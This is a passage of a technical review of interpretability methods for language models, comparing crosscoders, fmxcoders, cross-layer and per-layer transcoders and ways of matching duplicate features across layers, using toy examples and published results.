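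Latents like the digit detector can be interpreted as good descriptions of persistent features, although Demou and colleagues regard them as a failure to find cross-layer features. Whether a token is a digit is clear from the token itself, and the residual stream can carry that information through all eight layers. We should therefore expect a good description of this feature to have an encoder that needs only one layer to detect it and a decoder that writes it to all eight.

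### Shared weights and random masking

The paper attributes narrow reading to two properties of standard crosscoders. Each latent has a separate set of weights for every layer, and nothing ties these sets together. The loss also does not reward a latent for reading from a second layer if the first already yields the right activation.

Fmxcoders address the first problem by building each weight from three small matrices. The encoder weight for dimension $j$ of the stream, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$ is

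$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\, G^{(2)}_i\, G^{(3)}_\ell\big),$$

where the trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The decoder has the same form. All latents share the layer matrices $G^{(3)}_\ell$, which hold only 1,512 numbers in total in the Pythia-410M encoder. An update to a latent's own matrix $G^{(2)}_i$ generally changes its weights at all eight layers at once.

Factorization ties the layers together without making a latent read more of them. In the Pythia-410M encoder, each latent's own matrix has 8,154 entries, almost as many as the 8,192 separate weights it would have in a standard crosscoder. Setting the latent's weights at seven layers to zero imposes 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 conditions, which leaves nearly a thousand degrees of freedom for reading the eighth. Factorization alone therefore left functional coherence near 2. It stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 even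 when Demou and colleagues cut the number of parameters to an eighth, because the loss still did not reward reading more layers.

Random layer masking rewards latents that draw on many layers. During training, it sets each layer's input to zero with 5 percent probability on each token, independently of the other layers, and the fmxcoder must still reconstruct the true activations at all eight layers. A latent that relies on one layer disappears whenever that layer is masked. With a masking probability of 10 percent, mean functional coherence reaches about 4.

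Masking without factorization does not have this effect. According to the paper, it only adjusts weights at layers that a latent already uses. This may be because a latent switches off when the mask removes its only input, and so receives no gradient from the reconstruction error on the tokens where another layer would have helped. With shared matrices, updates driven by other latents can still change how an inactive latent reads its input.

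It is less clear that reading more layers makes latents better. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, judged whether the tokens that activate each latent share a meaning or only a surface pattern. It labeled 3 to 13 times as many latents "semantic" in masked fmxcoders as in standard crosscoders, but the two differ in factorization as well as masking. A separate test measured how well the single best latent classified texts by properties such as topic or language. Fmxcoders without masking had the highest average score on all four models. Masked fmxcoders, whose latents read more layers, scored about 5 to 9 points lower.

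Demou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their main results come from a single training run per model and variant, so the variation between runs is unknown. The experiments cover eight middle layers, one dictionary width and one sparsity rule, and the search over masking probabilities and matrix sizes was coarse. They also note that GPT-4o-mini does not always reliably separate meaning from grammar.

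### The same feature can score 1 or 4

The four-layer model shows that functional coherence can't establish whether a feature draws on many layers. In the persistence case, the stream contains A at strength 1 after every layer. An encoder that reads only layer 1 produces an activation of 1, and so does one that gives each layer a weight of a quarter. Their activations match for any amount of A, so with the same decoder they give identical reconstructions.

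| Case | Strength of A in the stream | Encoder weights | Activation | Functional coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Amplification or joint formation | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amplification or joint formation | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Functional coherence describes how the dictionary represents the model's activations, not how the model computes the feature. A feature that one layer computed can therefore get the highest possible score, and a feature that four layers built can get the lowest.

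Noise can break the tie between encoders, but not necessarily in favor of those that read many layers. Suppose every layer adds some unrelated interference along A's direction. Because the stream is a running sum, each later reading contains all the earlier interference plus some more. If the additions are independent, the later readings are just noisier copies of the first, and the most accurate encoder for a persistent feature reads layer 1 alone. Real layers also remove interference, so layer 1 alone won't always be best, but the possibility makes an average score of 2 look less like a malfunction.

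Causal crosscoders read one layer per latent by design, so every latent has a functional coherence of exactly 1. Lindsey and colleagues still found them promising for circuit analysis, where it helps to know at which layer a feature first becomes readable.

Masking also breaks the tie, and in this example it always favors spread. With a 5 percent chance of masking, the encoder that reads only layer 1 gives an activation of 0 on one token in twenty, so its average squared error is 0.05 at each layer it reconstructs. The encoder that reads all four layers usually loses only a quarter of its activation when masking occurs, so its average squared error is about 0.014. Training will prefer the second encoder even though a single layer computed A. The higher functional coherence of masked fmxcoders thus confirms that masking changed what the dictionary reads, but it is not evidence that the model's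 features are more distributed than standard crosscoders suggest.

### Zeroing one of several near-copies

Neighboring layers have similar residual streams because each layer adds to what is already there. Even if a layer adds a perpendicular vector a third as long as the stream, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after is 0.95. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half mostly change the stream much less than those in the first. Setting the stream at layer 3 to zero while leaving layers 2 and 4 intact creates a combination that no real text produces, because the stream would have to vanish and then reappear in full one layer later.

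Statisticians know this problem from importance measures that shuffle one input of a model and record how much its predictions worsen. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status, for which shuffling creates pregnant men. In their simulations, two correlated inputs scored too high in random forests and neural networks because the models had to extrapolate to the shuffled data. The scores ranked the inputs correctly in linear models. Hooker and Mentch also proved that an input's expected score in a linear model depends only on its coefficient and its own variation, regardless of its correlations with other inputs.

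A crosscoder latent is computed linearly until the ReLU and the selection of the strongest activations, so its functional coherence mostly summarizes its encoder weights, scaled by the activations they multiply. This describes the encoder reasonably well but doesn't show whether other layers contain the same information.

The thresholds can still distort the summary, because a layer's usual reading may not be zero. Suppose the encoder's reading at each of four layers is 5 when A is absent and 6 when it is present. The encoder weights the layers 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then subtracts 5, so the latent's activation is 1 when A is present. Zeroing layer 1 removes 4.2 and switches the latent off. Zeroing any other layer removes 0.6, of which 0.5 is constant background. The relative changes are 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and functional coherence is 2.8. If we instead replace each layer's reading in turn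 with its usual value of 5, the changes are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score falls to 1.4.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about zeroing parts of a language model, and reruns its main experiments with average activations instead as a check. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes several options, including substituting the activation from a different input. Zeroing also treats the two kinds of dictionary unequally, because a masked fmxcoder receives zeroed layers throughout training, while a standard crosscoder receives them only in the test.

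Retraining the dictionary without a layer would avoid impossible inputs but risk the opposite error of underrating that layer. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that dropping an input and refitting can greatly underrate the input if it is highly correlated with the others. In persistence, a crosscoder retrained without layer 1 could read A from layer 2 just as well, so layer 1 would seem unimportant even though it is the only layer that computed anything.

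### Norms that make shared concepts look exclusive

The reverse error can occur in crosscoders that compare two models, where a latent's decoder norm can be much smaller in one model even though both models represent the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues measured how common this is at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They called a latent "chat-only" if its norm in the base model was at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. The crosscoder trained with the summed penalty on decoder norms had 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them represented something that was also in the base model.

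The paper identifies two causes. In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty shrinks its base decoder vector to zero, leaving the concept in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model through other latents. The summed penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones, so it does not favor merging them. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, one latent chat-only and the other base-only, with identical directions.

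Their check, latent scaling, ignores the base decoder and asks how well the latent's chat vector explains the base model's actual activations. For latent $j$ with activation $f_j$ and chat decoder vector $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, it finds the best multiplier

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \big\rVert^2,$$

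where $h^{\text{base}}$ is the base activation. The same fit to the chat activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. To identify the cause of a false exclusive, Minder and colleagues repeat the comparison on two parts of the activations. A high ratio in the reconstruction error points to shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstruction itself points to decoupling. They count a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

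A second crosscoder, trained with BatchTopK, largely avoided both problems. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations per batch and does not penalize norms directly. Minder and colleagues tested whether the latents affect behavior by adding selected latents to the base model's activations, running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidate latents with the most chat-specific norms closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the crosscoder trained with the summed penalty, ranking latents by their norms failed to identify the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling worked.

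Decoder norms can still mislead with BatchTopK. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, planted known concepts in synthetic data and found that crosscoders learn concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama had, on average, about 11 percent of their combined norm in Qwen. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that crosscoders can miss rare, small differences altogether when models are fine-tuned on narrow tasks. They use norms only to shortlist three latents per model, then add or subtract each latent's vector while the model runs to see whether the model's behavior changes.

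Latent scaling would need one change to work across layers. A feature's direction can drift between layers, so the test at layer 3, for example, should fit a new vector instead of rescaling one from another layer. If the latent's activation then predicted much of what layer 3 contains, a decoder norm of zero there would be an artifact. This would correct a false gap in a norm profile, but a feature that persists across layers would pass the test even at layers that did nothing to compute it.

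## Does one joint dictionary describe a model better than one dictionary per layer?

Decoder norms and functional coherence describe individual latents, but researchers can also compare whole dictionaries. If several layers contain the same features, one joint dictionary should need fewer latents than a separate dictionary for each layer. Joint fitting should bring no benefit when the layers have nothing in common, so researchers can use the gap between the two kinds of dictionary to estimate how much structure the layers share.

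Dictionaries must be compared on both reconstruction error and sparsity, because any dictionary can reconstruct activations better by keeping more latents active. Suppose one dictionary leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained with 50 active latents per token, and another leaves 15 percent with 100. Neither is clearly better, but a third that leaves 15 percent with 50 is better than both. Researchers therefore train each kind of dictionary at many sparsity settings and plot its error against L0, the average number of active latents per token. The resulting curve, called the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, shows the lowest error that kind of dictionary reaches at each L0. If layers share structure, the joint frontier should lie below the per-layer one.

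To draw both curves on the same axes, we have to decide how to count active latents across layers and which dictionaries to treat as the same size. These choices can reverse the result.

### One active latent or four

For ideal dictionaries of the four-layer model, we count the latents active on a token where all the features of a case are present. In the multi-step case, the count depends on whether B ever occurs without C, which could happen if layer 3 needs some input besides B.

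| Case | Residual stream, four SAEs | Residual stream, one crosscoder | MLP outputs, four dictionaries | MLP outputs, one joint dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amplification | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Joint formation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Multi-step, B sometimes occurs without C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-step, B and C always occur together | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the residual stream, a joint dictionary needs fewer latents than per-layer dictionaries in every row, even for persistence, where only one layer computes anything. Joint fitting saves no latents for persistence when the dictionaries are fit to MLP outputs. Comparing CLTs with PLTs, which both predict MLP outputs, is therefore more informative about computation than comparing crosscoders with SAEs on the residual stream.

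The table counts a crosscoder latent once, however many layers it writes to. If we instead count it once per layer, the persistent feature counts four times in the crosscoder, just as it does in the per-layer dictionaries, and the crosscoder's count is no longer lower. The first rule measures how concisely a dictionary describes the whole model, and the second measures how concisely it describes each layer.

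### Equal totals or equal widths

Dictionary size has the same ambiguity. With the sizes used in *fmxcoders*, a crosscoder covers eight layers and has 16,384 latents, 64 of which are active per token. There are two natural ways to choose eight SAEs to compare it with.

| | Crosscoder | Eight SAEs with equal totals | Eight SAEs with equal widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents available to each layer | 16,384 | 2,048 | 16,384 |
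| Latents in total | 16,384 | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Active latents available to each layer | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Active latents in total | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| Number of weights, relative to the crosscoder | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |

If a crosscoder has as many latents as the per-layer SAEs combined, an ideally trained one does at least as well as the SAEs. It could copy them exactly if each latent read and wrote at only one layer and had zero weights everywhere else, and under the summed penalty on decoder norms, this copy would have the same loss. Only the size of the crosscoder's advantage is therefore informative. Each crosscoder latent also takes about eight times as much compute to train, because it has weights at all eight layers.

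When each SAE is as wide as the crosscoder, the SAEs together have the same number of weights as the crosscoder and need the same training compute. The SAEs now have the advantage, because each has 16,384 latents for a single layer, while the crosscoder has the same number for all eight. The crosscoder would lose nothing from this if every feature spanned all eight layers. It also still has one advantage, because its encoder reads every layer and can detect a feature that is faint at one layer by reading it at another.

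### A crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues made the comparison on both bases. They trained one crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and, as a baseline, a separate SAE on each layer. For each compute budget, they searched for the best combination of latent count and training steps. They kept the sparsity coefficient fixed and mainly compared the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, rather than measuring the full tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity.

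With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had substantially lower loss than separate per-layer dictionaries. The penalty is summed over every layer a latent writes to, so the lower loss did not come from penalizing shared latents less. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the improvement to using one latent for a feature that appears at many layers, which leaves more latents for other features.

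With the same training compute, the result reversed, and the per-layer SAEs reached a lower loss than the crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

That factor of two gives an estimate of how much the layers share. Each crosscoder latent takes 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE latent. If both kinds of dictionary train on equally many tokens, a crosscoder that needs twice the compute must have about a ninth as many latents. One crosscoder latent then replaces about nine SAE latents. It would replace 18 if every feature spanned the whole model and one latent could cover it perfectly. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the best number of training steps may differ between the two kinds of dictionary.

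The crosscoder's advantage was largest when Lindsey and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against the number of active latents in the whole model. They added up L0 over the 18 SAEs but counted each crosscoder latent once, and they call the resulting benefit dramatic. Much of it could come from features that stay unchanged in the residual stream, since a feature present at all 18 layers counts 18 times for the SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues note that grouping SAE latents with similar activations after training might in theory lower the SAEs' count in the same way, though the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult.

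### Narrower windows and one-way latents

A single gap doesn't show how far the sharing extends through the model. Lindsey and colleagues also trained windowed crosscoders, in which each latent reads from and writes to only a window of $K$ layers. Setting $K = 1$ gives separate SAEs, and $K = 18$ gives the full crosscoder. They hoped to find a width that kept most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute.

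As $K$ varied, the loss changed roughly linearly between the two extremes, with no obvious best width. If most features occupied bands of about three layers, the loss should have stopped improving soon after $K$ passed 3. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute. The layers therefore seem to share structure over both short and long distances, which fits the gradual decay of many decoder-norm profiles in the same model.

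The weakly causal crosscoder, whose latents write only to the layer they read and later ones, needed a dictionary 3 to 4 times as large to perform as well as the full crosscoder.

The four-layer model illustrates a possible reason for the full crosscoder's lead. In amplification and joint formation, the stream contains A at strengths 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A weakly causal latent that reads layer 1 can write to all four layers, but it has to detect A at a quarter of its final strength, where interference from other features can easily hide it. One that reads layer 4 detects A reliably but can't reconstruct the earlier layers. The full crosscoder can read A at layer 4 and use it to reconstruct layer 1. Some of the lead may therefore come from using later layers to describe earlier ones, although information in the model only flows forward.

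The weakly causal variant used compute slightly less efficiently than the SAEs and slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder. Most of its compute goes to its decoders. Lindsey and colleagues think that software that skips inactive latents could reduce this compute enough to make the variant more efficient than the SAEs.

### When the crosscoder reconstructs worse

In *fmxcoders*, by contrast, standard crosscoders reconstruct activations worse than SAEs on all four models. The table gives mean squared error on held-out text, followed by the percentage of variance explained. The last column is for fmxcoders without masking.

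| Model | SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.53 (92.6%) | 0.64 (87.0%) | 0.32 (93.6%) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 (99.2%) | 0.05 (98.6%) | 0.03 (99.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 (97.8%) | 0.31 (96.9%) | 0.22 (97.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 (87.0%) | 3.29 (78.1%) | 2.03 (86.3%) |

Whether this conflicts with the 2024 result depends on how the researchers matched the dictionaries. According to the main text, the SAEs and the crosscoders have the same hyperparameters. If these include the width and the number of active latents, this is the equal-width comparison, in which the SAEs have eight times as many latents, both in total and active on each token. In that case the two results would agree, because the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues also fell behind when compute was equal.

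The match is uncertain, however, because *fmxcoders* does not list the width or L0 of the SAEs separately and, in the caption of the results table, attributes the SAE settings to an earlier paper by the same five researchers.

The SAE figures may also cover different layers from the crosscoder figures, or average over the layers differently. Dividing the mean squared error by the unexplained fraction of the variance should give the total variance of the activations, which doesn't depend on the dictionary. But the result on Gemma is about 15 for both kinds of crosscoder and about 12 for the SAEs, and on GPT-2 Small it is about 5 for the crosscoders and about 7 for the SAEs. Explained variance is probably the safer measure because it corrects for the scale of the activations. The standard crosscoder explains less variance than the SAEs by about 9 percentage points on Gemma and 5.5 on GPT-2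 Small, but by less than 1 on the Pythia models.

The fmxcoder results suggest that training causes much of this shortfall. An fmxcoder has the same number of latents and active latents as the standard crosscoder, and about as many weights. The standard crosscoder can express any encoder and decoder that an fmxcoder can, because it has no constraint tying its layers together. With ideal training, it should therefore fit the training data at least as well. Yet on Gemma, the fmxcoder closes more than nine tenths of the gap in explained variance between the standard crosscoder and the SAEs. Results from the standard crosscoder alone would therefore greatly underestimate how much the eight layers share.

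### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues trained both CLTs and PLTs on their 18-layer model. With the same number of latents, CLTs did better on reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated tests of interpretability. One test gave the language model Claude texts that activate two different latents and measured how well it identified which latent further examples belonged to. The other measured how well it identified which of two similar prompts had activated a latent. The largest CLT for this model has 10 million latents, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent and an average of 88 active latents per token.

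Part of the sparsity advantage may arise because the CLT penalty favors latents that write to many layers, and L0 counts each of these latents only once.

CLT latents also have more weights. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a CLT has 17 encoders and 153 decoders, while a set of PLTs has 17 of each. If every encoder and decoder has the same width, the CLT has five times as many weights, so PLTs with the same number of weights could have five times as many latents.

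In an appendix, Ameisen and colleagues compare CLTs with per-layer transcoders at equal training compute. CLTs do better on some measures and about the same on others, because they need far fewer latents for the same performance. Equalizing compute shrinks their lead but does not reverse it, whereas it did reverse the crosscoder's lead over the SAEs. This is some evidence that the outputs of different MLPs are related in ways that go beyond persistence in the residual stream.

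Replications on smaller models found similar results. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with researchers from five organizations, published results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. On GPT-2, CLTs generally outperformed PLTs, even with the same number of weights, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". The main measure was the replacement score of attribution graphs, which was highly correlated with reconstruction error.

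The replication also tested less resource-intensive substitutes for cross-layer decoders, including skip PLTs and incremental CLTs. In a skip PLT, each transcoder also has a linear map from the MLP's input to its output. The map has no latents, so the sparsity penalty doesn't apply to it. Skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but their replacement scores on GPT-2 were no better. In an incremental CLT, each latent has an encoder and a decoder at every layer, and its activity accumulates with depth. Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of weights. With an added linear map, they performed about as well as CLTs of that size.

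The difference nearly disappears in an image model. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of transcoder on the 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32, which has one token for each patch of an image and an extra token that summarizes the whole image. They replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoders and measured how often it still classified images correctly. The original model was right on 80.4 percent of ImageNet-100 images.

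| MLPs replaced at all 12 layers | With PLTs | With CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| For every token | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| For the summary token only | 80.5% | 80.9% |

In a related model with smaller patches, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs mostly from latents that read the same layer for patch tokens, but from latents in many earlier layers for the summary token. Cross-layer decoders may therefore add little for patches, which would fit the small differences in the table.

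However, classification accuracy doesn't measure reconstruction error, because an error that leaves the predicted category unchanged doesn't affect it. The transcoders were also trained on the original model's activations, so when they replace all the MLPs, the later ones receive inputs that the earlier ones have distorted. A CLT could therefore reconstruct every layer better when each is evaluated separately and still score no higher on this test.

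Training a CLT still takes a lot of compute, which limits how many models researchers can use to compare CLTs with PLTs. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trained a CLT for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. This CLT has 65,536 latents per layer and about 20 billion weights, more than fifteen times as many as Llama 3.2 1B itself. PLTs of the same width would have 4.3 billion in total. The software's CLTs explain roughly 70 to 80 percent of the variance on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but Draye and colleagues did not train PLTs for comparison.

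*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It includes CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters, so other researchers can compare the two kinds of transcoder on those models without training their own.

### Redundancy is enough to produce a gap

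Lindsey and colleagues interpret their crosscoder's lower loss at equal total latents as evidence of redundant, linearly correlated structure across layers. This is a statement about the activations, and a simple calculation shows why joint fitting can't support a stronger one. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ at one layer and $b$ at another, and that the two strengths have correlation $\rho$. If a latent's activation tracks $a$ exactly, the best linear prediction of $b$ from that activation leaves this fraction of its variance unexplained:

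$$\frac{\text{unexplained variance of } b}{\text{total variance of } b} = 1 - \rho^2.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the latent leaves 19 percent of the variance at the second layer unexplained, while with a correlation of 1 it explains all of it and a second latent is unnecessary. How well one latent can replace two depends on how closely the two strengths vary together, not on which layer computed the feature or what that layer took as input.

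In the residual stream, the gap between joint and per-layer dictionaries can be largest when the layers add the least to the stream. If layers 2 to 4 of the four-layer model wrote nothing, the stream would be identical after every layer. A crosscoder could then describe all four layers with a quarter of the latents that separate SAEs would need, even though only layer 1 had computed anything.

A gap between CLTs and PLTs could come from amplification or joint formation, which save the same number of latents in the first table. It can't come from idle layers, because they have no output to predict. Ameisen and colleagues group amplification and joint formation together. They hypothesize that several MLPs might jointly perform a single computational step, and they treat a series of layers that amplify the same early feature as the most extreme case. This grouping obscures whether the later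 layers depend on the earlier ones.

Joint fitting can also use one fewer latent by skipping a step the model actually performs, such as the one from B to C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model.

Another possibility is that some of what a CLT gains from its extra decoders is linear prediction, like that of the linear map in a skip PLT. That map has no threshold, so it can't compute a new feature, but it still reduces the reconstruction error. It also lets earlier latents influence later MLP outputs, since whatever they wrote to the stream passes through it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that linear maps between layers, shared by all latents, might capture most of the benefit of a CLT's extra decoders. In the 2025 replication, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their collaborators list as open questions why cross-layer connections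 help and what they correspond to in the original model.

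## How many features found at different layers are copies of one another?

A joint dictionary merges copies of a feature during training. Researchers can also train a separate dictionary at each layer and then group the latents that seem to represent the same feature. If $n$ latents form $g$ groups, then $n - g$ of them are duplicates.

### Thirteen latents, three features

Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a circuit with three features across five layers, $L$ to $L+4$. Features 1 and 2 are present in every layer. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ compute feature 3 from them, so it is present from layer $L+2$ onwards. Separate SAEs for each layer therefore find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, for a total of 13 latents. Perfect matching would sort these into three groups, leaving ten duplicates.

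Merging also simplifies the causal graph. With thirteen separate latents, the graph needs ten arrows to show features persisting from one layer to the next, and four more to show two MLPs each combining two features. After merging, it needs only two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this simpler graph probably differs from what the model does.

Only one of the ten duplicates, the latent for feature 3 at layer $L+3$, reflects further computation, because a second MLP contributes to the feature there. The other nine exist because features persist from one layer to the next. If the MLP in layer $L+3$ had written nothing, the SAEs would still have found 13 latents in three groups.

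The four-layer model is ambiguous in the same way, because persistence, amplification and joint formation each produce one group of four residual-stream latents. These counts assume error-free matching, but every matching rule in use makes errors, and the kind of error differs by rule.

### Matching by direction

The simplest rule for identifying copies compares decoder vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two latents match if their similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. This works well for passive persistence, but it misses copies of features whose directions change across layers, as the directions of many crosscoder latents do.

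Suppose a feature's direction turns by 50 degrees at every layer. Latents at neighboring layers then have a similarity of 0.64, so none match, and the four latents count as four features. If the direction turns by 30 degrees instead, neighbors have a similarity of 0.87 and match, but latents two layers apart have a similarity of 0.5 and do not. The four latents then form one group if a latent can join by matching any one member, but two groups if all members have to match each other.

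In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the direction rule without a separate matching step. They used a single dictionary for all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, so copies share a vector by construction. To see where each vector was strongest, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer. These averages varied smoothly across layers. Vectors for the meanings of single words peaked early and then faded slowly, while vectors for longer patterns rose gradually to a later peak.

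A vector with the same direction can respond to different inputs at different layers. Yun and colleagues checked, for some of their vectors, how many of the 200 strongest activations at layers 4, 6, 8 and 10 fit the pattern they had identified. For a vector that responds to time spans in years, more than 95 percent fit at all four layers. For one that responds to unit conversions, such as inches followed by centimeters in parentheses, none fit at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5 percent fit at layer 8 and 95.5 percent at layer 10. The inputs that activated this second vector most strongly at layer 6 included film roles with the actor's name in parentheses.

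Yun and colleagues interpret the second vector as a feature that develops gradually. It could equally reflect multi-step computation, in which the model first detects parentheses and numbers and later builds a new feature from them. The direction rule would count the vector as one feature with four copies in either case, so it can overcount duplicates as well as undercount them.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson et al., ICLR 2025) also fits one dictionary to all layers, by training an SAE on the residual stream with each layer's activations as separate training examples. Unlike a crosscoder latent, each latent of this SAE has a separate activation at every layer, so we can see at which layers it is active on a given token. Lawson and colleagues expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

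One measure of how widely a latent's activity is spread over the layers is the variance of the layer number, weighted by activation. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a single latent was between 54 and 88 percent of the variance for all latents together, depending on the model. But on a single token, a latent's variance was about 1 to 10 percent of its variance over all tokens.

In the four-layer model, a latent for a persistent feature is equally active at all four layers on every token where the feature is present, so its variance is 1.25 both on one token and over all tokens. A latent that is active only at layer 1 on half of its tokens and only at layer 4 on the other half has a variance of zero on each token but 2.25 over all tokens. The measured latents are much closer to this second pattern, which simple persistence would not produce.

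This may be partly because the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, so a feature that persists unchanged drops out when 32 others are stronger. Drift may also contribute, since the SAE would then need different latents for the same feature at different layers.

Lawson and colleagues looked for copies by measuring the similarity between the decoder vectors of every pair of latents and comparing the results with those for two sets of random vectors. One set was independent, and the other contained one noisy copy of each vector per layer, with a typical similarity of about 0.5 between copies. The SAEs had slightly more pairs of similar vectors than the independent set, but far fewer than the set with copies. This is good evidence that the SAEs don't contain many near-identical copies, but the test would miss copies whose directions differ a lot.

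They also tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, a linear map for each layer that translates its activations into the representation used at the last layer. This spread the latents' activity on single tokens somewhat more across layers, but the overall pattern remained. A linear map can turn only as many directions independently as the residual stream has dimensions. In superposition there are more features than that, so the tuned lens can't correct each feature's drift separately.

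### Matching by activation

Comparing activations avoids drift, because two latents count as a match if they are active on the same tokens with similar relative strengths, even if their decoder vectors point in different directions. Crosscoders in effect apply this rule during training.

The rule also matches different features that tend to occur together. In the multi-step case, suppose that B is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, that C is present only when B is, and that this happens on a fraction $q$ of B's tokens. If each feature is either absent or at full strength, the correlation between them is

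$$\text{corr}(B, C) = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}},$$

which is close to $\sqrt{q}$ when B is rare. If C accompanies B 80 percent of the time, the correlation is about 0.89. Even if C is missing from half of B's tokens, the correlation is still about 0.71, enough to pass a threshold of 0.7. The count then treats B and C as copies, and the step between them disappears. A higher threshold helps only if the data contain enough tokens where B occurs without C.

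### Giving every latent one partner

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) treats matching as an assignment problem. Each latent at one layer gets exactly one partner at another layer, and the method chooses the pairs that minimize the total squared difference between their weights. The paper uses SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

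Because squared differences depend on scale, Balagansky and colleagues first adjusted the weights. A latent in these SAEs is active only above a threshold $\theta$, and thresholds grow with the residual stream from layer to layer. They divided each latent's encoder weights by $\theta$ and multiplied its decoder vector by $\theta$, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the length of the decoder vector reflect the scale of its layer. This improved the matches.

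Balagansky and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether matched features had the same meaning by comparing their written descriptions. It labeled almost no pairs as the same in the first layers, but more after layer 10. When the researchers matched features in layers 10, 12 and 20 with features in later layers, the descriptions gradually became less similar, but remained substantially similar for about five layers.

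The poor matches in the early layers may come from the SAEs rather than Gemma. The average number of active latents was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and Balagansky and colleagues consider such jumps the main explanation. When they chose SAEs whose sparsity varied less between layers, the matched latents of one layer predicted the next layer's stream much better.

One-to-one assignment also gives a latent a partner when no good match exists. In the multi-step case, the layer 3 dictionary has a latent for C, but the layer 2 dictionary has no corresponding latent. If the two dictionaries are the same size, C's latent has to pair with something unrelated. If one latent at layer 2 corresponds to two narrower ones at layer 3, only one of them can be its partner. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one to one. Counting duplicates therefore requires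 choosing a maximum weight difference and discarding the pairs that exceed it.

### Two training runs on the same layer

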